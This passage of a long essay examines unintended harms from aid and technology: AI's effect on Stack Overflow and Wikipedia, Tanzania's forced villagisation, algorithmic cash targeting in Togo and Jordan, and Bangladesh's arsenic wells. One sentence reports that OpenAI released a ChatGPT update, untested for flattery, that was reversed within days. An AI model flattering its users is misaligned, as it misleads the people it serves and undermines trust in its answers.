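Reddit's programming communities did not show a similar drop. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared posts on matching topics at Stack Overflow and Reddit with posts from a year earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, and daily visits fell by about 12%, but Reddit showed no detectable change. They attribute the difference to social ties, since people go to Reddit for company as well as answers. This is plausible, but they did not separate the effect of social ties from the effects of other differences between the sites. Their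 data also end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether activity on Reddit fell later.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost some readers, but there is less evidence that it has lost writers. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived in countries that did not yet have the summaries. The English articles lost about 5% of their search visits, or some 100 million a month. Americans make up about 40% of the English edition's traffic, so if the entire loss came from them, their visits fell by roughly one-eighth.

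Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not study editing, but they cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that after ChatGPT's release, views fell more for Wikipedia articles that resembled its output. Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence that editing fell. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of English Wikipedia's first 25 years, treats the direct impact of chatbots as uncertain.

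Editors can also use AI to write more. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) examines WikiVault, an AI tool for editors of the Korean Wikipedia. Four weeks after editors used the tool on existing articles, those articles were still about 2.6 times as long as similar articles on which it had not been used. Longer articles are not always better, but other editors had left much of the new text in place.

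### Has the knowledge disappeared or moved?

Public posts can fall without a fall in knowledge. Programmers may be solving as many problems as before, but in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the Stack Overflow figures fit this explanation equally well. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn.

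Some of the evidence supports this more hopeful view. The questions that disappeared were mostly easy ones about popular topics, and the archive probably already held answers to many of them. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and conducted 11 interviews. They found that users still turn to these communities for complex questions and for ones where trust matters. But the researchers recruited partly through Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so they probably heard from too few people who had left the communities.

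Even if the reasoning has only moved to private chats, the public loses access to it. A solution in a private chat helps the person who asked and perhaps the AI company, which may train its chatbot on the conversation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could entrench the leading company, since its rivals cannot learn from its users' conversations. The public might get some of the knowledge back through better AI answers, but only on that company's terms.

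Kallel and El Louadi propose a test of the theory. If the theory is right, AI advice should eventually get worse in the fields where people have stopped sharing, because the AI depends on that shared knowledge. If advice in those fields keeps improving for many years, the theory is probably wrong. So far the evidence shows a large fall in public sharing on one important site, but not that programmers, or people in general, know less.

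### How far the comparison with grain holds

Free AI answers, like free grain, benefit the people who use them. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve problems faster and helped professionals write faster and better. But producers lose in both cases. Farmers lose income, and volunteers lose readers, votes and questions that gave them reasons to write.

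Unlike grain, knowledge isn't used up when people use it, so many programmers can read the same answer. People would go hungry within a year if farmers stopped planting, but if programmers stopped posting, the archive of answers would lose value only as software changed and the answers went out of date. This slower decline leaves more time to respond but makes the damage easier to overlook.

AI companies also built their products from contributors' own work, whereas Ethiopian farmers had no part in growing American wheat. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) report that Stack Overflow and its sister sites made up about 3.4 times as large a share as Wikipedia of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Contributors may therefore feel exploited as well as unnecessary. Wachs and colleagues cite a study of the photography site Unsplash, where photographers uploaded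 less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training set.

The same dependence gives AI companies a reason to keep contributors active, which a country with surplus wheat did not have. But no single company has much reason to pay for public posts that its competitors can also read.

### Paying and crediting contributors

An aid agency that buys grain locally gives farmers a reason to keep planting. AI companies have made deals with some of the sites they rely on. OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to bring the site's content into its models, and Google has a data-sharing agreement with Reddit. The sites' owners made these deals, but volunteers wrote the posts. This is like an aid agency buying grain from a warehouse after farmers donated it. Pang and colleagues report that the OpenAI partnership led to protests over the use of contributors' work.

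Links in AI summaries have had mixed results for the sites they credit. AI Overviews often link to Reddit, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to the summaries. Wikipedia lost visits, even though it is also among the sources that AI summaries cite most. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit gained because it rarely ranked near the top of ordinary search results, so the links brought it new attention.

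The proposal most like buying locally is in *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026). An AI company would send a forum the questions its model could not answer well, and the forum would publish the ones it wanted. This would create new demand for contributors' work without payment. Fono and colleagues avoid money because volunteers might resent others profiting from their unpaid answers, and because the forum might come to depend on its sponsor.

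The researchers tested the idea only in simulations, using real questions from Stack Overflow's sister sites and three small AI models. The AI company got 51–63% of the benefit it would have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 58–70%. The simulations measured the company's benefit by how uncertain its model was about a question and the forum's by page views, so they cannot show whether volunteers would want to answer questions from an AI company.

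The evidence for simple recognition is stronger. In a randomised trial with 22,856 Stack Overflow users, Wachs and colleagues gave some new questions an anonymous upvote, a click that marks a post as useful. Within four weeks, 18.4% of recipients had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the other users. The effect was still detectable after twelve weeks. Part of it arose because upvoted questions were more visible and so more likely to be answered, and people who had received help seemed more willing to give it. The trial took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, and a gain of two percentage points is small compared with the fall in posting since then.

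## Planned villages in Tanzania and cash payments targeted by algorithm

In the 1970s Tanzania's government moved millions of rural people into planned villages, and many had to give up land they knew well. Farmers know a great deal about their soil, weather and pests that they seldom write down, so officials who plan for them can easily miss it. Some governments now use phone records, satellite images and statistical formulas to decide which families are poor enough to receive cash payments. The officials who run these programs don't tell people where to live, but they also rely on a simplified picture of people they have never met.

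### From voluntary to compulsory villages

Tanganyika gained independence from Britain in 1961 and became Tanzania after uniting with Zanzibar in 1964. Most of its people lived in scattered hamlets. Julius Nyerere, the first president, wanted them to move together into villages, because the government could not bring a school, a clinic, clean water or a tractor to every isolated homestead. He also hoped that villagers would farm some land in common, an idea he called *ujamaa*, which roughly means "familyhood" in Swahili. The plan also had a political aim. The country had more than 120 ethnic groups, and *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the villages and their schools as tools for turning them into one nation.

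At first people moved to new settlements by choice. In *Peasants and Bureaucrats*, Coulson (1975) counts about 1,000 settlements that formed in 1962 and 1963, roughly half of them led by the ruling party's youth league. The Ruvuma Development Association, a group in the south, inspired many of the ideas in Nyerere's policy papers of 1967. But many settlements ran into problems, and officials could not supervise so many projects. They came to believe that change had to be planned.

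Mapolu reports in *Tanzania* that the country's first planned settlements numbered 23 by the end of 1965, with about 3,400 farming families. Officials controlled the land, tools and seed, sold the harvest, and paid the farmers whatever remained after costs. The settlers came to see themselves as government employees, and some walked out when they thought the pay was too low. The settlements cost a great deal and produced little, so the government abandoned the approach in 1966.

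It then went back to persuasion, offering schools, water and clinics to people who joined an ujamaa village. Nyerere spent weeks at a time working in villages. But in 1969 the party disbanded the Ruvuma association of independent villages. Carlitz and colleagues date compulsory settlement to the end of that year, when the government set a target of moving the whole rural population by 1976. Mass removals began only in 1973. Mapolu's figures show that the pace changed abruptly.

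| Date | Villages | Residents | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,956 | 531,000 | 271 |
| 1973 | 5,628 | 2.0 million | 360 |
| After the first full year of compulsion | 6,384 | 9.2 million | 1,433 |
| 1977 | 7,300 | more than 13 million | 1,849 |

Between 1973 and 1977 the number of villages rose by about 30%, but the average village became five times as large. Officials mostly packed people into existing settlements or built very big new ones.

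Not all the residents counted in the table had moved. Some farmers already lived in large villages, which officials only had to register. James Scott, an American political scientist who wrote the best-known account of the programme, puts the number who moved at about five million, while Mapolu says nine million. Most moved 8 kilometres or less. Some officials used violence, and people's old houses were destroyed, but in most places people did not resist the removals violently.

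### Sites, plots and fields

The government gave district officials a deadline and almost no guidance on how to meet it. Historians cited by Carlitz and colleagues say that convenient access was the main criterion for choosing a site, and that some planners looked for "blank spots" on the map. A site beside an all-weather road was easy for officials to visit but not necessarily good for growing maize. DeLong's review of Scott's book, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), quotes Scott's findings that some farmers ended up on poor soils on high ground, and others on land that was unfamiliar or unsuitable for their crops. Mapolu writes that people who had lived in isolated homesteads "now found themselves in mini-towns", with houses built close together in straight lines.

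Moving a few kilometres can matter a great deal to a farmer. For a rough calculation, suppose each household needs 6 hectares, 2 under crops and 4 left to recover, and all the land around the settlement is usable. In a hamlet of 10 households, every field is within about 450 metres of the centre. A village of 350 households, close to the average size in 1977, needs land up to 2.6 kilometres away. A farmer with a field at the edge walks for more than half an hour each way, and nobody is near enough to chase off birds, monkeys or thieves.

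Farmers in the scattered hamlets had solved this problem by living beside their crops. Some of their methods looked disorderly to officials. Many farmers cleared a field, farmed it for a few years and then left it so that the soil could recover, a practice called shifting cultivation that colonial governments had tried to stamp out. Farmers also often grew several crops in one field so that a pest or a dry month was less likely to ruin everything, whereas planners preferred a single crop in neat rows. Herders moved their cattle to wherever there was grass, and Scott calls the attempt to keep herds in one place a disaster for the pastures.

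Kikula's *Policy implications on environment* (1997) blames the crowding of people and animals into villages, together with rigid land-use plans, for the breakdown of traditional land management and damage to the land. The crowding also encouraged cholera and cattle disease. Officials could have learned this by asking the farmers, but they had little reason to, because the government judged officials by how many people they had moved.

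### What happened to harvests

Tanzania ran short of food in the mid-1970s and had to import large amounts of grain. Many writers blame the villages. There is good evidence that resettlement did harm, though how much is poorly established.

The production figures are confusing. Mapolu says that farm output fell in many cases and that production for export declined, yet also reports that food crops grew by 5% a year and export crops by 3% a year between 1972 and 1980. This may be partly because officials could count only crops sold through official channels. State agencies bought crops at prices the government set, and farmers who disliked those prices could eat their harvest, smuggle it or sell it privately. Recorded sales may therefore have fallen more than production did.

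Several regions also had severe droughts from 1974 to 1976, when most people were moving, according to Carlitz and colleagues. Mapolu cites Coulson's finding that rainfall figures for the decade do not support drought as the explanation for the shortages. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a decade of ordinary rainfall can include very dry years in particular places. Mapolu adds that a country with so many climates should be able to make up for a bad year in one region with crops from another. But moving food between regions requires transport and sellers who find the price worthwhile.

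The effects of the drought are hard to separate from those of the villages because officials offered drought relief to people who moved. One historian says that from the state's point of view the drought was a "blessing in disguise". Districts with worse drought in 1976 had a somewhat larger share of people in villages, so simply comparing harvests would make some of the drought's damage look like an effect of the villages. The choice of regions could mislead in the same way, since the government largely spared prosperous areas where farmers grew valuable export crops.

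*Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu, 2016) concludes that such a hasty programme, with unclear goals and some coercion, was unlikely to improve the rural economy in the short term. A 2012 doctoral thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, who later worked on the study by Carlitz and colleagues, looked at the longer term. It found that decades later, the areas affected by the programme had better schooling and public services, which was some of what the government had promised, but people there consumed less and so seem to have ended up poorer.

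None of these studies can show whether bad planning or force did more damage, because rural Tanzanians experienced both at once. In a gentler programme in the 1970s and 1980s, planners laid out plots and basic infrastructure in seven Tanzanian cities, and residents built their own homes. *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, by Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues, found that by the 2010s the neighbourhoods planned on empty land had better housing than adjacent areas that had also started out empty. City housing differs from farming, but this result is a reason to doubt that planning from above always fails.

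The villages were more successful at nation-building. Carlitz and colleagues compared people of primary-school age during the programme with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less resettlement. About two decades after the programme ended, those who had attended school in heavily resettled districts identified more strongly as Tanzanian rather than with their ethnic group. They also respected the state's authority more, approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to new political lessons at school. The government repealed the village law in 1982, after the economic failures of ujamaa, a costly war with Uganda and a debt crisis.

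### Scott's explanation

Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, groups the Tanzanian villages with Soviet collective farms and the planned city of Brasília. All of them began with officials who wanted to make society more *legible*, Scott's word for simple enough for a distant authority to record and manage. A state needs names, addresses and maps to tax people or send their children to school, and it may change people and places to fit its records. For example, officials imposed surnames so that they could tax people. Officials in the Tanzanian capital could hardly keep track of scattered farmers who moved every few years, but they could easily count 350 houses in rows beside a road.

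Legibility alone does not cause disaster, in Scott's view. Three other conditions have to be present:

- *High modernism*, a strong confidence that experts can redesign social life from above with the help of science.
- An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
- A civil society too weak to resist, meaning that people have no independent unions, parties, newspapers or associations through which to object.

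In 1973, Tanzania met all four conditions to some degree. Nyerere's party was the only legal one, and the government had replaced traditional chiefs with its own officials. In 1975 it also abolished the farmers' cooperatives. Yet the state was weak compared with Stalin's, and Scott thinks this spared Tanzanians something worse. Farmers complied slowly, traded unofficially or left, so the plan was carried out less completely.

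According to Scott, the planners' deepest mistake was to assume that they held all the useful knowledge. He uses the Greek word *metis* for local practical knowledge, which people gain "only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks". For example, a farmer in one valley adjusts the planting date each year to the soil, the insects and the first rains, and could not easily turn this into a rule that an official could apply in a hundred other valleys. Resettlement therefore destroyed some of the farmers' knowledge, since much of it was about a place where they no longer lived.

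### Objections to Scott

DeLong, an American economist, admires the book but thinks Scott rediscovered an argument that the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made against socialist planners before and after the Second World War. Hayek argued that useful knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among many people, and that no central board can collect them in time to act. DeLong finds it odd that Scott's index has six references to Hayek and none to Mises, given how closely the arguments match.

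The complaint about credit is fair, but Scott's argument differs somewhat from Hayek's. Hayek believed that market prices solve the problem, because a price reflects what many buyers and sellers know. Scott thought that large markets also flatten local differences, as the political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *High Modernism made our world* (2024). Grain merchants need standard grades just as tax officials need standard surnames. A follower of Hayek would have told Nyerere to free crop prices, while Scott would have cared more about whether farmers could refuse to move.

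In a 1999 review called *The Aestheticising Vice*, the economist Paul Seabright objects that Scott tells stories readers are already inclined to believe. Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in southern France. In the 1970s a couple with no experience of making wine bought land there and followed the advice of two professors, who said that science could replace centuries of tradition. The wine was a great success, though a reader would expect the venture to fail. Seabright points out that people who enjoy stories about the folly of experts still want textbook knowledge when their children are ill or when they board an aeroplane.

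One vineyard is weak evidence, and some of the professors' advice may have come from a skilled winemaker's practical knowledge. But the objection does point to a weakness in the book's evidence. Scott chose schemes that failed, as the subtitle says, so his examples can't be used to estimate how often large plans fail. He also writes little about local knowledge that was wrong. Farmers know their own fields from long experience, but they cannot see a virus, and no community developed a polio vaccine from experience alone.

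Some of Scott's own examples also show the benefits of standardisation. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce and pine, and DeLong notes that forest owners grew richer for about a century before the soil and the trees deteriorated. DeLong adds that English farmers of an earlier period found good crop rotations through systematic experiments, so careful measurement can improve a farm without ruining the land. Farrell makes the stronger claim that people could not live lives they now consider acceptable without the abstractions that governments and markets use. Scott conceded this a little grudgingly, but never convincingly explained how to keep the benefits and avoid the disasters.

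Planners can also misdescribe a country without forcing anyone to move. In *The Anti-Politics Machine*, the American anthropologist James Ferguson (1990) studied a rural development project in Lesotho. Basotho men had been leaving to work in South Africa for generations, and their wages supplied about 70% of the average rural household's income, against 6% from crops. Yet a 1975 World Bank report described the country as a traditional farming society that the modern economy had barely touched. The project, which the World Bank and Canada funded, tried to get people to raise cattle for sale. But many families did not want to sell their cattle, which they kept as savings for when the migrant worker came home for good. Ferguson argues that development agencies needed to describe Lesotho's problem as poor farming, because they had farming projects to offer and could do nothing about South African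 labour policy. The project did little for farming, but it extended the government's presence in the mountains.

### What an exclusion error is

Modern programmes that pay cash to the poor have to identify them, and few poor people have payslips or tax records. An *exclusion error* occurs when a programme leaves out somebody it was meant to reach. Suppose that 300 families in a district of 1,000 are poor, and the government can afford 300 payments. A formula picks 300 families, of whom 180 are poor. It misses 120 of the 300 poor families, so its exclusion error rate is 40%. The 120 payments to families who are not poor are inclusion errors.

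Whether missing 40% of the poor families is a good result depends on the alternative. A lottery would reach only about 90 of them and miss 70%. Visiting every home might miss 25% but take a year. If the government could afford only 150 payments, even a perfect list would leave out half of the poor families.

### Emergency cash in Togo

When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no up-to-date register of poor households and could not safely send interviewers to compile one. It set up a cash programme called Novissi that paid people through their mobile phones. At first it chose people by the occupation on their voter registration, which favoured informal workers in and around the capital. To reach poor people in the countryside, the government worked with university researchers and the charity GiveDirectly on a different method.

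They first used satellite images and survey data to estimate which areas were poorest, and picked 100 of the country's nearly 400 cantons, or small districts. Then they interviewed a sample of phone users about their living conditions. A machine-learning model compared the answers with each person's phone records and found patterns that went with poverty, such as a low balance. The model could then estimate the spending of every registered subscriber in the chosen cantons, including people nobody had interviewed. People whose estimated spending fell below a cut-off received roughly $15 a month for five months. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, point out that the technique was originally used to target online advertising.

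Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, checked the rankings against survey measures of poverty. Phone data produced 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the other options the government was considering, such as paying everybody in the poorest areas. These reductions are relative, so if another method missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss about 47 to 58. In the rural programme it still missed roughly half of the people who should have qualified. The researchers also estimated that phone data would have produced 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods based on a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

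So phone data was modestly better than the other choices available in an emergency, but it was a poor substitute for knowing people's circumstances. The comparison also leaves out some of the people who could not register because they lacked a voter card or access to a phone, and the poorest people are the most likely to have no phone. However, the researchers found no sign that the model especially disadvantaged women or particular ethnic groups.

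Bjorkegren and Blumenstock say the programme succeeded because it was adapted to local conditions. The team built a payment system that worked for all mobile subscribers and interviewed tens of thousands of people so that the model would reflect what poverty meant in Togo. The designers also intended to stop using the method after the pandemic. Blumenstock helped to develop the system, so this is partly an account of his own work, but the published error rates let others judge it.

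Phone data can help tell poorer people from richer ones, but it may miss a change in one person's life over a few months. In a randomised trial of Novissi, surveys showed that the money improved recipients' food security and mental health, but researchers could not detect these benefits in phone records (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*). A family that suddenly loses its income could therefore still be scored as if it were getting by.

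### Cash and a secret formula in Jordan

Jordan's National Aid Fund used a more conventional formula for Takaful, a permanent programme that the World Bank helped finance. The fund first removed applicants who broke certain eligibility rules, then ranked the rest by 57 indicators, including household size, property, and water and electricity use. The families that the formula ranked poorest received monthly cash.

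A formula of this type estimates a family's standard of living from indicators that are easier to check than income. Analysts use a survey that records both living standards and the indicators to work out how much each indicator should add to the estimate. If families with a car spend 40 dinars a month more than similar families without one, the formula adds 40 dinars for every car. The estimate may be right on average and still be badly wrong for a family whose old car has no fuel, because none of the 57 indicators records that.

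The international campaign group Human Rights Watch found such cases in *Automated Neglect* (2023). People whose families needed a car for work or for fetching water believed the car had counted against them. The group also criticised the use of water and electricity bills, because a poor family may have high bills if its home is badly insulated or its appliances are old. The fund did not publish the indicators' weights, so rejected applicants could not work out why. Human Rights Watch recommended moving towards universal payments, for example to every child or every elderly person, which do not require ranking people by poverty.

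Interviews with people who were turned down can show that the formula makes mistakes and what kind, but not how many. The government and the World Bank argue that ranking concentrates a limited budget on those who need it most. The fund also visits homes to check applications and accepts complaints, so it does not rely entirely on the formula.

Suppose the 300 payments in the earlier example are worth 100 dinars each, a total of 30,000. The 180 poor families on the list get 18,000 dinars between them, and the 120 poor families the ranking mistakenly leaves out get nothing. If the government instead divided the money equally among all 1,000 families, each would get 30 dinars. No poor family would be left out, but poor families as a group would get only 9,000 dinars, half as much as under the ranking. Advocates of universal payments reply that a programme for everybody attracts more political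 support and so a larger budget, which may be true but is hard to count on.

Both sides should want an up-to-date formula. *Moving Targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used surveys from six countries and found that such formulas become steadily less accurate over time, because families' circumstances and the link between the indicators and poverty both change.

### Scott's four conditions in Togo and Jordan

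Both programmes depend on legibility. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine-learning algorithms continue bureaucracy's work of sorting people into categories and acting on those categories. An official in 1975 had a few broad categories, while an algorithm can combine many weak signals to classify each person almost individually, so it can discard less information than a village register did. Elsewhere, Farrell asks whether machine learning might capture some of the unspoken knowledge that Scott valued, and leaves the question open. Neither cash programme captures much of it, since a phone balance is weak evidence of a failed crop or a sick parent.

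High modernism describes these cash programmes less well than it describes Tanzania's planned villages, because neither Togo's government nor Jordan's tried to redesign how people live. The Togolese team also treated its model as a temporary tool and measured its errors. Tanzania's planners did neither before moving millions of people. Jordan's programme comes somewhat closer to high modernism because it was permanent and its formula was harder to question.

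The third condition, an authoritarian state that uses force, is only partly met. One family has governed Togo since 1967, and Jordan's king appoints the government. But neither programme forced anyone to take part, and recipients could spend the money as they chose. This freedom is the most important difference from Tanzania, and it limits the harm. A Tanzanian family moved to a bad site could lose a farm that had fed it for years, while a family given a bad score gets no help but is no worse off than before, although going without help can be very serious for people who have nothing else.

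Exclusion by a formula is also harder to resist. Tanzanian farmers could slip back to their old fields or sell their crops at night, and if enough of them did, the plan visibly failed. An excluded family cannot refuse to cooperate, because nobody is asking it to do anything.

That makes the fourth condition, a weak civil society, more important than it first appears. Farrell and Fourcade use the history of American credit to explain why. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly Black ones, a practice called redlining. Anyone could see this on a map, so residents knew who had been treated like them and could organise. Individual credit scores replaced the map, and people with low scores had no obvious way to find each other or to say what was wrong. Some lenders now use signals as obscure as a phone's average battery level, and scoring systems adjust to people's behaviour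 without their knowing how they have been classified. Families rejected by a secret formula, in Jordan or elsewhere, are in much the same position. They can complain individually, but they cannot easily show that they share a grievance.

A government may be able to publish the rules its algorithm uses without making them useless. The practical argument for secrecy is that people will cheat if they know the rules, and Bjorkegren and Blumenstock accept that this happens. In a study in Kenya, people learned how an algorithm assessed their phone use and changed it to get a better result, but an algorithm designed to account for such changes performed better. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock also think an opaque model may be acceptable in an emergency, but they consider it essential for ordinary social programmes to explain to people who qualifies. When researchers in Nairobi tried to explain simple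 algorithms to residents of poor neighbourhoods, negative numbers and fractions caused difficulty, and the researchers had to find plainer explanations.

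## Untested wells in Bangladesh and an untested ChatGPT update

Tanzania's planners had to force people to move, but Bangladeshi families chose to use the wells that aid agencies promoted, and bought most of them with their own money. The well water carried far fewer germs than pond water, but in many places the untested water contained arsenic, which has no taste or smell. Officials later urged people to stop drinking from the contaminated wells. That advice may have led to the deaths of young children, because some of the water they drank instead carried more germs. In April 2025 OpenAI made a comparable mistake when it released a version of ChatGPT that it had not tested for flattery, though this mistake took days rather than decades to reverse.

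### 8.6 million shallow wells

Ponds and rivers in Bangladesh often contain human waste. In the 1970s diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 infants, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011). UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, therefore worked with the government to install tubewells, which are narrow pipes with hand pumps that draw up groundwater. A shallow tubewell cost about $200 and could stand beside the house, so a family had little need to carry or store water.

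Private firms soon installed millions more. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at about 8.6 million shallow wells by the 1990s, and says that at least 94% of rural people had moved from surface water to groundwater. Infant deaths from diarrhoea fell to about 13 per 1,000. Many people credit the wells, but Wu and colleagues think the evidence is weak, because families also gained better toilets, better food and oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that replaces lost fluid.

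Nobody tested the new wells for arsenic. Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* that experts did not yet regard arsenic as a problem in water supplies, so the standard tests left it out. When the British Geological Survey sampled 2,022 wells in 1998, 35% exceeded Bangladesh's legal limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre. At that rate, testing just ten random wells from the same areas would probably have revealed the problem, because the chance of all ten passing was about 1% (0.65¹⁰).

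UNICEF's measure of success could not detect the problem either, because it counted everyone with a tubewell, ring-well or tap as having safe water. In 1997 UNICEF reported that Bangladesh had passed the 80% target, four years after researchers confirmed that some of the country's wells contained arsenic.

### From skin lesions to red paint

Arsenic harms people slowly. Discoloured or hardened skin typically appears about ten years after a person starts drinking contaminated water, and cancer after more than twenty. K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first cases in 1983, in patients from the Indian state of West Bengal. By 1987 several patients had come from Bangladesh. Researchers confirmed contamination there in 1993, in Nawabganj, one of the least affected districts. In the 1998 survey, 4% of samples from Nawabganj exceeded the legal limit, compared with 96% from Chandpur.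 Nationwide, about 20 million people were drinking water with arsenic above the limit.

Smith and colleagues called this the largest mass poisoning in history and urged the government to act without waiting for more surveys. They argued that cholera or malaria required complicated programmes, but that "the response to arsenic contamination is clear-cut: provide arsenic-free water". Their detailed advice was more careful. They wanted officials to close badly contaminated wells once they had found a temporary replacement, and to filter and chlorinate any surface water that people drank.

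In 1999 the government and its donors began testing about 5 million wells. Testers painted 1.4 million red, for unsafe, and 3.5 million green. Health workers told families to stop drinking from red wells, and about a fifth of the population switched to another source, a large response to a public health message.

The preferred replacement was a deep tubewell, which reaches layers that contain little arsenic. At about $800, it cost too much for most families, so neighbours usually had to share one. The government's 2004 arsenic policy favoured surface water over groundwater because officials wrongly feared that the deep layers would also prove contaminated.

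### Child deaths after the campaign

Wells a few steps apart can have very different arsenic levels. About 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one, and nothing on the surface shows which wells are contaminated. So within a village, it was roughly random which families had to give up their wells. Buchmann and colleagues used this randomness to study what happened to children.

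The sample covered 2,862 households and 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007, from 162 villages in Barisal, a district where more than 60% of wells were contaminated. In 2009 the researchers tested the shallow well nearest to each home and grouped the households by whether that well was contaminated. Within villages, the two groups did not differ detectably on 19 of 20 characteristics, including measures of wealth. Only 1% of the households were still drinking contaminated water by then, so almost every family with a contaminated well had switched.

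The researchers compared how child mortality changed in each group after 2000. In their simplest calculation, the share of children who died before age five fell by 5.8 percentage points in households with clean wells, but by only 1.1 points in households with contaminated wells, which had to switch. After they adjusted for parents' education, income and other differences, the gap was 5.2 points, an increase of 46% over the clean group's death rate of 11.1%.

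The margin of error for this figure runs from about 13% to 80%. The estimated increase in deaths before the age of one was similar, at 48%, but could be due to chance. If diarrhoea caused about a quarter of child deaths, as an earlier estimate suggests, deaths from it must have nearly tripled to raise the total by 46%. Lokuge and colleagues had predicted in 2003 that giving up shallow wells would increase a household's risk of diarrhoea by only 20%. One possible reason for the difference is that families who walk farther for water also drink less of it, which makes dehydration more dangerous for a sick child.

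Two checks support the idea that the change of water source was responsible. First, children near the most contaminated wells did no worse than those near moderately contaminated ones. They should have done worse if arsenic, or some feature of the land that goes with it, had caused the extra deaths.

The second check compared households by their access to deep wells. Child mortality rose most in households with no deep well within 400 metres. It did not measurably rise where families had at least one or two within that distance for every ten births a year in the village, but few families had that many. For a child with better access than three-quarters of the sample, the estimated increase was still 3.9 points, compared with 5.4 for a child with no deep well nearby. The pattern was clearer for deaths before the age of two than for deaths before five, where it could be due to chance.

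The study is good evidence that the campaign harmed children in these villages, but weaker evidence about the size of the harm or the rest of the country. The sample included only households with an adolescent girl, because the researchers had first collected the data to evaluate a programme for girls. The team later retitled the paper *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure* (2022), which emphasises how close the water is.

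### The dispute over adult deaths

Buchmann and colleagues doubt that the campaign saved many adults, which might have justified the harm to children. They asked household heads when their parents had died, and found that before 2000, parents in homes with contaminated wells were no more likely to die in a given year than parents in homes with clean wells. After 2000, they were 27% more likely to die. The researchers conclude that arsenic had little direct effect on adult deaths in these villages, and that switching water sources shortened adults' lives too.

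Arsenic's delayed effects suggest another explanation. Most of the wells dated from the 1970s to the 1990s, and arsenic can take more than twenty years to cause cancer. Extra deaths would therefore have started to appear around 2000 even if every family had kept its old well. Smith and colleagues report that deaths from arsenic in northern Chile kept rising for 40 years after the worst exposure began. The 27% figure is also uncertain, since the researchers obtained ages at death from only 53% of households and the true increase could be close to zero.

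A 2025 study in the medical journal *JAMA* had a much more hopeful result for adults. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) explains that researchers followed adults in Araihazar, another heavily affected area, measuring arsenic in their urine up to six times between 2000 and 2018 and recording deaths until 2022. Average levels fell by more than half as people changed wells. Among the 10,977 adults analyzed, each drop of 200 micrograms of arsenic per gram of creatinine (used to correct for how diluted urine is) was associated with a 22% lower risk of death from chronic disease.

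Adults whose arsenic levels fell from high to low had a 54% lower risk of death from chronic disease than those whose levels stayed high, with an uncertainty range of 47% to 61% (Sylvia, 2025, *Reduced Arsenic exposure by contaminated water Linked to reduced mortality*). The adults whose levels fell had about the same risk as people whose levels had never been high.

Critics of this research worry about *confounding*, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the result. Wealth is the obvious candidate because richer people tend to live longer anyway, and in Araihazar clean wells were concentrated in richer villages, where families had 42% more assets. In an earlier study of the same group of adults, Argos and colleagues (2010) attributed about a fifth of all deaths to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues object that the study ignored these differences between villages.

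The 2025 study partly answers this objection. It tracks changes in each person's exposure instead of relying only on where that person lives. The researchers also adjusted for smoking, education and body weight, and got similar results when they compared people with similar characteristics. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Lower Arsenic in Drinking Water Reduces Death Risk* also lists socioeconomic status among the adjustments. Still, nobody assigned the wells at random, and families who found cleaner water may have had other advantages that the researchers did not measure. Some confounding seems likely because the apparent recovery is so complete, especially for cancer, given the long delay in Chile. Joseph Graziano, who led the research programme, told Columbia Magazine that the size of the effect was extremely surprising.

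Lower arsenic exposure probably does save adults, though perhaps fewer than the 54% figure suggests. This is compatible with the evidence on children, because the main results in the *JAMA* study concern chronic disease in adults and would not show a rise in deaths from diarrhoea among toddlers. Arsenic does most of its known damage over decades, while diarrhoea from contaminated water can kill a small child within days. A family that switches wells may lose a child soon afterwards, even if the parents eventually live years longer. Switching can also benefit children, because long exposure to arsenic appears to lower IQ by five or six points, according to research cited by Columbia Magazine. Buchmann and colleagues think that an earlier study of children's mental development in Araihazar suffers from the same confounding as the work on adult deaths.

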